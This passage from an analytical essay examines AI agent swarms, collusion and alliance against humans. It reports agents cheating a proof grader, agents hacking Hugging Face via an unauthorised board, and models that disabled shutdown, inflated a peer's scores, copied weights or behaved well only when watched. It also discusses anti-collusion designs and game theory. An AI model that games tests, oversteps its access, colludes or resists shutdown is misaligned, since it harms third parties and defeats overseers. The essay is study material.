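Prover-beta examined the library, warned three other agents, demanded that the organisers disqualify the cheaters, and refused to prove anything more until they acted. Prover-rho checked that the trick worked but didn't use it. It posted a public warning, called the exercise "a sham" and quit. Prover-phi guessed it was in a test of AI behaviour and asked the organisers to cancel the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had used the trick, suggested fixes for the grader.

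None of this stopped the cheating. Clark reports that nobody was monitoring the complaints channel during the run, and that the agents could not challenge a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. Boycotts and resignations did the cheats no harm and left them with fewer competitors. Public warnings may have taught the trick to agents that hadn't noticed it, though there is no direct evidence of this.

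Even imperfect enforcement could have deterred cheating. Suppose an honest attempt at one of the remaining problems had a 10 percent chance of success, and an agent caught with a fake proof lost the credit for it and for two earlier proofs. Cheating would then earn more credit on average than an honest attempt only if the chance of detection was below 30 percent. Once agents had watched fake proofs pass one after another, they had reason to think that chance was close to zero.

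Hiding the agents' work from one another would have slowed the trick's spread, but the objectors discovered the fraud by reading the same library. DeepMind's researchers therefore recommend keeping such channels open and giving agents ways to settle disputes and punish repeated offences more severely. tbreak quotes them as saying the swarm suffered "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". That seems right for the 24 objectors, but it gives the 14 agents that cheated too much credit.

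### An unauthorised message board

The Hugging Face incident was much larger and did real damage. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work separately.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They found that the main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53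 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a single experimental OpenAI model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the members were agents working on impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

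A shared mistake then kept the agents working together. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the weakness. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would examine their records and fail any agent that had not obtained its flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the check they imagined, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that check worked. The mistake was hard to discover because each agent stopped running once it had submitted its answer, so it couldn't tell the others that it had passed.

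### Coordinators and recruiters

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder but able to use much more computing before it had to stop. It called itself PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark a part of the name that OpenAI withheld). The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent began handing out work.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that PHASEONE[big] sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments, and of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to PHASEONE[big]. It had no formal authority and no way to punish an agent that ignored it. Its share of assignments fell from about 20 percent on 9 July to about 5 percent on 11 July, when other agents were directing the attack.

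Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. PHASEONE[big] appointed long-running agents as recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. The recruiters often argued that the volunteer had nothing to lose. Many agents had already seen their flag by a forbidden route, which they called being "poisoned", and assumed the grader would fail them for it.

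An agent called KAM1196A promised to run one of these experiments, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent replied that KAM1196A was poisoned anyway, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. KAM1196A reasoned that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but fairness required it to go ahead. It appears to have done so, though Wijk and colleagues are not certain. The other agent's argument was wrong because KAM1196A could have passed by submitting its flag, but neither agent knew that.

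Other agents responded differently to the same kind of risk. EARLY[big] still had a very large budget and worried about giving up its own chance, but agreed after several agents urged it to. Agent 49903 had invented one type of risky experiment but cancelled its own attempt minutes before finishing because it thought the danger to its score was too great. Agent 53927 announced an experiment and then sent no further messages, and the others warned against repeating it. Almost all of these agents were copies of the same model, so the differences probably came from their situations, what they had read, or chance.

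### Joining the attack and refusing to join

On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and a second agent confirmed that it worked. The share of agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. That share is based on 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them took part only briefly.

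Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list their apparent reasons. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain passwords or equipment the group could share | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
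| To carry out an assignment | 25 |
| To reset the program in its own task | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check this list carefully. If it is roughly right, direct orders mattered less than the news that the attack worked. Three quarters of the agents joined without an assignment, and almost all of them hoped to find something useful for their own task.

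Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, but few held back because of it. One agent concluded that another was acting maliciously and refused to take part. A second agent continued the attack but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A more typical agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the records found that between three and six agents had considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

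Many of DeepMind's agents protested while almost none of OpenAI's did, partly because of which agents were present. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's review of these incidents, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The 1,200 agents that found it were therefore a small and unrepresentative part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. DeepMind's library was open to all 100 agents, including honest ones.

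The agents' incentives also differed. A DeepMind agent that cheated took a problem away from the others, so honest agents had their own reason to object. When an OpenAI agent found a way to cheat, it shared the method, and the victim was a company outside the group. DeepMind's agents also had somewhere to complain, even if nobody was listening, while some of OpenAI's saw no way to reach a person. Because the two groups ran on different models as well, it is impossible to tell how much each difference mattered.

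### Holds, vetoes and forged names

The agents on OpenAI's board developed rules for working together. An agent could declare itself the owner of a job, ask the others to stop with a "hold", or block a proposal with a "veto". Sometimes the rules worked. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the group for permission. Another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. In another case, a file that only one agent was supposed to change disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections, and replaced the file when none came. The file's owner later thanked the teammate.

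At other times the rules did little to restrain the agents. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, got no reply and went ahead. Another found that someone had changed its work even though it had asked for a hold. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent, whose programs were blocking a queue that others needed, had "ignored our pause requests". But the group waited when JAN183411, the agent that had gained the deepest access to Hugging Face, asked it to.

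Only the agents' goodwill enforced these rules. They probably worked best when waiting did little harm, or when the agent asking had something the others wanted. The dispute over the queue was a small conflict within the group, whose members shared an aim but also each wanted their own programs to run.

The agents also had trouble knowing who was speaking, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally used another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began signing important messages with secret keys. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published the matching public keys, which let others check their signatures, and had sent a total of 429 signed messages. But at least one agent seems to have obeyed a signed order without checking the signature.

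### Recruitment or conversion?

Most of the agents on the board appear to have been recruited. They arrived with a test they could not pass honestly, and the group offered them information, tools and help. They could join without changing their goal.

OpenAI thinks some agents' goals changed. It lists "agents adopting goals from one another" as one of four causes of the incident, alongside cheating for reward, persistence at impossible tasks and unauthorised communication. One agent noted that its task had been a hacking challenge but it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Others collected passwords and gained access that might be useful to the group without checking whether these would help with their own tasks.

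The risky experiments are less convincing evidence of conversion than they first appear. A volunteer that believed its own task was already lost gave up nothing it valued. Agents that arranged to send information to the board after they had finished are a stronger case, because they accepted some risk for a result they would never see. But even they may not have acquired a new goal. Training may already have inclined the model to help other agents, in which case the board only gave it a way to do so. Wijk and colleagues noticed almost no free-riding and only a few explicit trades, which fits a general readiness to help.

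Researchers could distinguish recruits from converts fairly simply by recreating such a board with harmless tasks and telling some of the agents that the grader makes no extra check. Recruits should then submit their answers and leave, while converts should stay and keep working for the group.

### Did training teach agents to follow one another?

OpenAI trains its models to split large jobs among several agents, which exchange messages through an official tool. It believes the agents carried this habit into situations where they had no such tool. In a technical report on the incident, OpenAI examined one of the training runs behind the model responsible for most of the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same during that run, but training reinforced serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, and these became much more common.

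The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that OpenAI also blames this kind of training for the agents' readiness to defer to one another. This is plausible, because a message assigning work in training normally comes from an agent that serves the same user. A model can therefore do well by following the message without checking who sent it. The agents on the message board, however, did not all serve the same user. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it doubted it had permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

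The tendency did not depend on one test or one leader. Clark describes an incident in June in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, mostly to share answers and ways around their restrictions. In early July, OpenAI erased an older message board while repairing the system that held it, without realising how important the board was. Within a day of the tests resuming, new agents were communicating again.

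Still, nobody has separated the effect of training from the effects of impossible tasks or of having so many copies of one model. The question was outside the scope of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI could answer it by training two versions of a model, giving only one of them practice at delegation, and testing which more readily follows orders from strangers.

### How reliable is the record?

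Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 agent records, which they estimate cover a little over 90 percent of the board's activity from 7 to 13 July. That was far too much to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, even though copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was describing. They warn that the model may have made the group look better coordinated than it was, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

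The investigators could not run the main model, and their remit did not cover events after 13 July. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report and allowed only thirty word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so many of the published thoughts are paraphrases. Agents had faked entries in about 7 percent of the records, apparently as small tests. The number of messages and the rough number of participants are therefore more reliable than any account of why a particular agent joined.

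### A swarm of prompts or a warning?

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says that OpenAI and many commentators have made the incident sound far stranger than it was. He describes an agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for its next action and then carries it out. If it runs long enough without supervision, it will drift away from what its users wanted. He also argues that a model's written reasoning may not be the real cause of its actions, and that models were trained on many stories about AI running amok and may be imitating them. Melanie Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI going rogue hides the human decisions behind the incident.

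Newport's warning about written reasoning is a good one, and it applies to the table of motives and to KAM1196A's talk of fairness, but not to what the agents did. Whatever the cause, they divided up work, followed instructions from strangers and in some cases ended their own runs. Newport's article originally described the swarm as a standard technique in which one program hands subtasks to others, but he added a correction on 1 September saying that OpenAI had been running many hundreds of independent programs.

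Good evidence supports his and Mitchell's view that human choices mattered. OpenAI had relaxed its usual safeguards for the test. When it later gave agents the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, their tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, and was surprised by how many had worked together and how willing they were to make sacrifices for the group. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She fears that a future group could hide inside an AI company, win over each new model during development, and gradually gain control of the company's work.

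The incident supports the first part of Cotra's argument better than the last. It showed that hundreds of agents can organise themselves within days and that newcomers will join quickly. But the newcomers already shared the group's goal of passing a test. A group trying to take over a company would have to recruit models that had useful work to do and no wish to take over, and keep recruiting them without being noticed. Cotra acknowledges that the agents on the board made little effort to hide from people, though she thinks they easily could have. At the end of August 2026, she predicted that the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation of this kind within six months.

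## Whether AI systems would fight each other or side together against humans

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together easily because they shared a goal. It is less obvious what AI systems with divergent goals would do if humans stood in the way of something they all wanted. Some people hope to stay in control by setting such systems against one another, for example by rewarding one AI for reporting another's misconduct. An AI that doesn't share human goals probably doesn't share other AIs' goals either, so it has no reason to be loyal to them.

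### The case for an alliance against humans

An online essay, *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, argues that this plan would fail. It imagines several AGIs of similar power that will soon be too capable for humans to supervise. The argument has five steps:

1. None of the AGIs cares about humans for their own sake.
2. Humans hold resources that the AGIs want, and the AGIs would gain more by taking them together than by serving humans.
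3. The AGIs can negotiate with one another faster and more precisely than any of them can with humans.
4. Parties that negotiate more often have more chances to protect their interests, so the terms come to favour them.
5. The AGIs expect to be able to divide the gains afterwards.

The essay compares humans to a pre-industrial tribe whose land two industrial nations want to colonise. The nations are old enemies, and neither has anything against the tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to guide one nation to the resources it wants and lead the other into a trap. The offer is good, but the nations meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe. At one meeting, the first nation hints at the tribe's hostility to score a small diplomatic point. The second nation grows suspicious, which makes the trap less likely to work and the tribe's offer less valuable. Eventually the second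 nation makes the first a better offer, and the two nations divide the land.

AIs could also cooperate in more exotic ways. Very capable AIs might reason so similarly that each could predict the others' choices without communicating. They might inspect one another's code or hide messages in ordinary text. The essay considers all of these plausible but unnecessary for cooperation, since oligarchs who hate one another still exploit the same population.

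AIs don't need similar goals to ally against humans. Suppose humans can shut down two AIs, A and B, unless the two work together, and that if the AIs win, they will toss a coin to decide which of them gets everything. If A values its own victory at 1 and both B's victory and a shutdown at 0, the alliance is worth 0.5 to A, which is more than a shutdown. The coin toss would be worth no more than a shutdown only if A valued B's victory at −1 or lower. That would be true of two AIs with exactly opposite goals, but not of most pairs.

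However, humans can offer A more than survival. If they promised A 60 percent of the prize for helping them against B, A would prefer that to the coin toss, provided it trusted them.

### What colonial powers did

A commenter on the essay objected that real colonial powers, unlike the two nations in the story, raced and fought one another for territory, and local peoples took sides. The author asked in reply how often the colonised ended up better off as a result, especially when they tried to play both sides. The commenter answered that results varied, and that the Cherokee did much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, probably in part because of which colonisers each had allied with.

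History undermines the claim that powerful rivals will join forces against a weaker party, but it doesn't show that the weaker party gains when they don't. In the Seven Years' War, some Native American nations fought alongside France and others alongside Britain. The two empires made peace in 1763 and transferred land between them without asking the people who lived there.

### A game with three parties

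Whether AIs would side together depends partly on how coalitions form. Suppose humans and two AI factions, A and B, are competing for a prize worth 100, and any two of them can defeat the third and take everything. If A and B agree to split it evenly, humans get nothing. Humans can then offer A 60 and keep 40, which leaves both better off. B, now left with nothing, can offer humans 50 and keep 50. A is then left out and can make an offer of its own.

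No division ends this process. For a division to be stable, each pair must already have at least the 100 that it could take by itself:

A + B ≥ 100, A + humans ≥ 100, B + humans ≥ 100

If three parties are dividing 100 units and any two can take all of it, a division is stable only if every pair already gets at least 100 between them. Adding up the three pairs' totals counts each party twice, so the three shares would have to total at least 150, which is more than there is to divide. Game theorists call the set of stable divisions the core, and here the core is empty. Even an equal three-way split fails, because any two parties could raise their shares from 33 to 50 by excluding the third.

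People who play such games do reach agreements. In *Equal division among the few* (2025), Funaki, Sol and Willinger had groups of three play a game of this kind repeatedly, with new partners each time. Over 86 percent of the coalitions that formed had two members, and the most common division was an equal split between those two. So one player is usually left out, but nothing in the game determines which one. We can conclude that it would be the humans only if we assume some difference between humans and AIs.

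### Human weakness

The most obvious difference between humans and AI systems as allies is strength. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, each have a strength of 45, humans have 10, and the stronger side always wins. Humans are then as valuable an ally as either AI, because an AI allied with humans would have 55 against the other's 45.

This changes if a narrow advantage isn't enough to win. In *The Core*, their course notes on game theory, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham define a veto player as one without whom nobody else can win. They show that all-or-nothing games like this one have a stable division only if there is a veto player, and that players without a veto then get nothing. Suppose winning takes a combined strength of 60 out of 100. A and B can win together, but neither can win with only humans on its side. Both AIs therefore have a veto, and humans get nothing in any stable division.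 If the AIs remained equal in strength, humans would need a strength of at least 20 before either AI could win with only their help.

Humans' weakness also means that an attacker would lose less by fighting them. If AI systems A and B each have 45 units of force and humans have 10, all of equal quality, then under Lanchester's square law A and B would lose less than 1 of their combined 90 units by defeating humans. A and humans would lose about 23 of their combined 55 by defeating B.

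However, if the AIs defeat humans, A still faces a rival as strong as itself. If A and humans defeat B and share the losses in proportion, A has about 26 left and humans about 6, so A no longer has a serious rival. An AI that considers what happens after the fight therefore has a reason to side with humans against the other AI. Humans have less reason to welcome this alliance, because nothing would stop their ally from turning on them later.

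AIs could also hesitate to attack humans together because each fears being attacked next. Suppose humans and three AI factions are equally strong, and any majority can take everything the others have and share it equally. The three AIs could rob the humans, but two of them could then rob the third. An AI that joined the first attack would have a one-in-three chance of ending up with nothing and a two-in-three chance of ending up with half of everything. On average it would get a third, which is more than the quarter it started with. It would still refuse if it valued half of everything less than 1.5 times as much as a quarter, which could easily be true of an AI that needs only modest resources for its goal.

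### Easier communication and similar origins

Bengio and colleagues think that AIs far more capable than people may find it easier to cooperate than humans do. They could communicate faster, use interpretability to read one another's internal workings, and reason better about situations where each side is tempted to cheat. No one would have to program them to collude, since collusion is the rational choice for any two AIs that can achieve their goals more easily together at humans' expense. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies expect to deploy billions of agents, and argue that developers should first make sure these agents cannot collude.

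Fast communication is probably the safest of these assumptions, but it doesn't guarantee trust, as the vending agents' short-lived cartel showed. AIs from different developers would also have trouble verifying one another's promises. Humans wouldn't necessarily have more trouble, because although they can't fully tell what an AI is thinking, a model's developer can examine it, test it and restore an older version, which a rival AI usually can't do.

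How similar the AIs are may matter more. Bengio and colleagues consider collusion especially likely between instances of one superintelligence, or between it and improved versions of itself, if they have the same goals by design. AI safety researchers disagree about how common such similarity will be. Those who expect AIs to be alike give several reasons:

- Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use copies of an existing model.
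- Rival developers will copy methods that already work, because a failed training run is so expensive.
- Developers will use one generation of AI to build the next, which may pass on its tendencies, good or bad.

Competing machines tend to look alike. The main fighter planes of the Second World War, such as the Spitfire, the Messerschmitt 109 and the Zero, were single-propeller metal monoplanes. But the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, developed two quite different designs at once because nobody knew which would work better.

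The main objection is that AIs with the same architecture can still have different goals, because developers train them further for different jobs. Even exact copies may want different things if their goals refer to themselves. For example, two copies that each want "my task to finish first" want different outcomes. Anthropic's three coding agents were copies of one model and still sabotaged one another. Similarity doesn't make AIs want to cooperate, though it probably helps those that do by making them better at predicting one another.

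If AIs turned out to share human goals to a similar degree, then probably either nearly all of them would side with humans or nearly none would. Playing AIs off against one another would be least useful if nearly none did, which is also when humans would need it most.

### Drexler's case that collusion is preventable

Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks the usual picture of humans against AIs rests on a mistake. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that it takes for granted that all the capable AIs will collude, when people can choose conditions that make collusion difficult:

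| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A plot works even if some refuse to join | A plot fails if anyone refuses to join |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | Few, limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that the others can see | Single decisions that the others can barely see |
| Every system knows the situation | No system knows the whole situation |

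In Drexler's design, some AI systems compete to propose plans while others compete to find faults in them. Humans choose a plan, specialised agents carry out its steps, and separate systems check the budget and the results. People already run large organisations in a similar way. Drexler argues that developers would want most of these features anyway, since varied critics catch more errors and a system with a narrow job needs less information.

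Suppose 20 AI critics examine a deceptive plan, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of staying silent. The chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If the critics are copies that see the same thing and always respond alike, that chance is 90 percent. Twenty copies then provide no more protection than one, so Drexler's scheme depends heavily on variety among the critics, which some researchers doubt will exist.

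Adding more systems also improves safety only when a plot needs all of them. Suppose each of 20 agents has an independent 10 percent chance of being willing to join a plot, and any three can carry it out. The chance that at least three are willing is 32 percent. With 40 agents, it rises to 78 percent. Some dictators keep their inner circle small for a similar reason, because a larger group makes it easier for a rebel to find enough support for a coup.

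Critics of this approach also object that, if 20 superintelligent systems would all do better by cooperating, they would probably find a way that their less intelligent designers had missed. Drexler replies that he only needs some workable arrangement to exist, so an example of a bad one doesn't refute him. This is a fair reply to the claim that collusion is inevitable, but it is less reassuring about what people will actually build. Companies now give agents long memories, let them talk freely and run thousands of copies of one model at once, which are mostly the conditions in the left-hand column.

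*Colosseum* (2026), a framework for testing collusion among language-model agents, gave agents in a cooperative task a secret channel. Most of the models tested showed a tendency to collude without being told to, so removing secret channels seems worthwhile. But the agents often made plans to collude in their messages and did not act on them, so a monitor that read only the messages would overestimate how much harm the agents did.

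### Models that protected other models

Drexler's AI critics have to report honestly on other AIs. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested something close to this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026). They gave a model an office task in which honest work would get another AI, its "peer", shut down. They never told the model to protect the peer. It learned only how well the two had worked together before, either from company files or from its own memory.

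The setting was a fictional company called OpenBrain. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication of the study, describes the six tasks:

| Task | How a model could protect its peer |
|---|---|
| Grade the peer's financial results, which deserve the lowest grade | Give a higher grade |
| Score 20 of the peer's answers, which fall below the pass mark | Invent a passing score |
| The same scoring, with access to the shutdown settings | Turn off the shutdown |
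| The same scoring, with and without monitoring | Follow the rules only when watched |
| Move recent files off a server that will soon close | Move the peer's files too, although they are too old |
| Delete files to free space on such a server | Save the peer's files on another server |

The files in the last two tasks held the peer's weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model.

Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that all eight models in a study protected their peers to some extent. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when it had worked well with the peer. Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97 percent of trials, and once changed the date on the file so it would qualify for the move. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly and argued that its peer deserved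 an appeal. Models also protected uncooperative peers, though less often.

Most models also protected themselves more when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 percent of trials when it knew of a peer, compared with 1 percent when it did not. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner".

The replication suggests that these results reflect a reluctance to harm any colleague, human or AI, rather than solidarity among AIs. It replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a bad review and kept everything else the same. Across the four models tested this way, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the AI. This is still a problem for anyone who relies on the models as critics, because inflated scores are equally misleading whether they come from kindness or collusion.

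The replication confirmed the general pattern in five models, including that they protected good colleagues more than bad ones, but could not confirm the size of the effect. Its figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, perhaps because Google had updated the model. The 99.7 percent figure may therefore no longer apply to the model people use.

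The behaviour does not seem to simply increase with ability. In the Qwen 3.5 family, smaller models were generally more protective than larger ones. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so. In 99 percent of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning identified the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification for ignoring them, so confusion alone does not explain the behaviour.

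No one has established why models do this. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the study, told Kahn that her team did not know. Possible explanations include role-play, imitation of patterns in the training data, and safety training that has made models too broadly averse to harm. Some earlier findings that models resist their own shutdown came mostly from prompts that stressed the task's importance, but Song said her team's prompts contained no such language.

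The study also leaves out the divergent goals on which the alliance argument depends. The peer made no demands on the model, and protecting it did not strengthen a rival. A closer test would give two AIs incompatible goals, let each one ally with either the other AI or a human, and vary what each potential ally could offer. Repeating the test with a second human in place of the other AI would show whether the models favoured other AIs.

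### Conflicts with humans on both sides

Humans have never acted as a single party. An AI that escaped from an American company might offer its services to North Korea, and a government at war might accept help from almost any AI. Some commentators therefore expect future conflicts to be between mixed groups of humans and AIs. They see little reason for humans to side with other humans, or AIs with other AIs, when their goals differ.

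Humans could achieve less if they were divided. In the example with strengths of 45, 45 and 10, humans decide the winner if they act together. If they split into two groups of 5 and each group joins a different AI, their contributions offset each other and the sides are level at 50.

A commenter on the essay proposed another possibility, in which AIs that partly share human goals could form a coalition with humans, because concern for people would give them something to agree on. AIs that did not share those goals would form a second coalition out of necessity, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War, and would probably turn on one another if they won. If AIs do vary in how far they share human goals, this outcome seems at least as likely as an alliance of all AIs against humans, since AIs that care about people would lose something by joining it.

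But having powerful AIs on the human side may not be enough. Bengio and colleagues warn that some attacks are much easier to carry out than to stop. A hostile AI could secretly prepare a lethal virus and release it. Friendly AIs might design a vaccine quickly, but people would still need months or years to test and manufacture it, and the attacker could release more viruses in the meantime.

### Humans caught in a war between AIs

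If AIs fought one another, humans who belonged to neither side might gain from it. Each faction would have a reason to expose the other's crimes, a losing faction might offer humans good terms for their help, and a long fight could weaken both factions.

How much a war between AI factions would weaken them depends on what happens to beaten machines. Suppose factions with strengths of 45 and 40 fight while humans, with 10, stay out. If beaten machines are destroyed, Lanchester's square law leaves the winner with about 21, so its advantage over humans falls from 4.5 times their strength to about twice. If beaten machines change sides, the winner ends with 85 and is 8.5 times as strong as humans. In that case, humans who waited for the AIs to exhaust each other would face a single AI much stronger than either of the original two.

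The fighting would also take place on machines that people use. If two factions were competing for a data centre and one cut the power, a hospital that stored its records there would lose access to them, even if neither faction had anything against the hospital. Similarly, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had nothing against the company.

Staying neutral could also be difficult. Bengio and colleagues point out that until robots can do most physical work, an AI would depend on people and their industry for energy and hardware. Each faction would therefore want human help and want to deny it to the other. To get that help, a faction could offer money or technology, or use blackmail. In a strongly hierarchical company or government, it would need to win over only the leaders, who could then direct everyone else. A power company that kept supplying both factions would be helping each one's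 enemy, and either faction might force it to stop.

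## Agreements that could prevent or end a conflict

Most warring AI factions would want a settlement, as would the people caught between them, but a commitment problem often makes one hard to reach because no court can hold either side to its word. Some proposed remedies use things that software can do and states can't, such as showing a rival the code that will make the decision. Others adapt human institutions to AI agents.

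### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same form as the earlier dispute over a server. Two agents get 3 each if they share the server and 2 each if both try to seize it. If only one tries to seize it, that agent gets 4 and the other gets 1. Without something further to help them cooperate, both try to seize it.

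Now suppose each side submits this program: "Share if the other program is identical to this one. Otherwise, seize." The two programs match, so both share and each side gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program seizes and A gets at most 2. Neither side gains by switching programs, even if they meet only once. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program back to 1984.

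The program is brittle, because one extra space in the other side's code is enough to start a fight. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program that instead searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will share. It shares if it finds one and seizes otherwise. Two such programs will share if the search is long enough, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that anyone who can prove "this claim is true if it has a proof" can also prove the claim itself. The claim that both programs share is of this kind, because both would find the proof and act on it.

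*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a simpler method. A program shares outright with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that averages 20 runs, until one run shares outright and all the others copy it. A rival that always seizes would get an average of 2.1, less than the 3 it could have had by sharing. With three parties, the number of runs can grow without end if each run simulates both of the others 95 percent of the time, because each run then starts an average of 1.9 more.

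### When the program is a neural network

Inspecting a rival language model's code reveals little about how it will behave, and the rival may be running a different copy. A digital fingerprint can prove which file was inspected, but not which file is running or whether the rival has other machines elsewhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) covers secure enclosures for AI hardware and ways for two parties to verify each other's hardware and code. Governments might agree to such inspections, but an AI faction hiding on stolen servers could not allow them without revealing its location.

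However, the prediction does not have to be perfect. In the server example, let A predict what B will do and then do the same. If A is right with probability q, B can expect

sharing: 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

seizing: 2q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 2q

Sharing is better for B whenever q is above 75 percent.

Language models can already predict what some simple programs will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. The models did worse on programs that made random choices. The programs came from a public library, and code written to fool a reader would be harder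 to judge.

A neural network could take advantage of this by writing a short program and giving it control of the disputed server. A rival would then need to understand only that program, provided the network could not override it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents running Kimi K2 write such programs and revise them over ten rounds, after seeing the opponent's previous version. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, purely self-interested agents displaced both.

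Duclaux and colleagues also studied partial transparency, in which each program has only limited information about the other, such as which family of models it belongs to. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. They treat this as a warning, because AI systems that are supposed to check one another could use the same information to collude. A developer who wants to avoid conflict between two trading agents might therefore show each more about the other, but should show an AI critic and the system it reviews less about each other.

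### The race to commit first

Systems that are transparent to each other can still disagree over who gets what. According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), program equilibria can produce any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. In the server example, one such outcome is a deal in which B always shares and A seizes a third of the time, which gives A about 3.3 and B about 2.3. Another is the same deal with the roles reversed. Each side would like to commit to the deal it prefers before the other side does the same.

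The game of chicken shows the danger. Here two factions want control of the same power station, and will wreck it if neither yields:

| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A insists** | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

If A makes itself unable to yield, and B sees this, B does best by yielding, which gives it 1 instead of −10. A gets 5 for committing first. In the version with cars, a driver commits by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. If both drivers do this at once, they crash.

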